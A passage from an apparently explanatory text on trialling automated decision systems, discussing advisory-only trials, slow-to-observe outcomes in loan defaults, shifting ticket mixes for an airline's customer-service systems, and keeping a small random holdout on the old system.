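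One safer option is to let the new system advise people who still make the decisions, as in the Wisconsin bail trial. This measures the value of the advice, but not how well the system would decide alone. The organisation can also begin with cases where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Those cases may have a different mix of hidden contexts from the dangerous ones, so success on them is weak evidence that the system would succeed on the dangerous ones.

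Some trials take too long because the outcome takes a long time to observe. A bank that wants to count defaults within five months of each loan has to wait five months after the last loan in the trial. Including more applicants would let it detect a smaller difference but wouldn't shorten the wait. If the bank replaces its model every three months, the result will come too late to be useful unless the bank can use the old trial to evaluate the new version.

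The mix of contexts can also change after the trial. If the share of flexible tickets rises from 45% to 60%, C's 10-point win becomes a 5-point loss, however large the trial was. The airline can prepare for this by looking up the ticket types of the people in the trial and measuring each system's success rate for each type. It could then calculate which system would do better for any future mix of tickets.

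If the airline doesn't know which fact matters, it can keep a random 5% of customers on A after it adopts C. With 20,000 cancellation questions a month, it could measure the gap between the systems to within about 3 points each month. As long as C is 10 points better, keeping those customers on A lowers the overall success rate on these questions by half a point.
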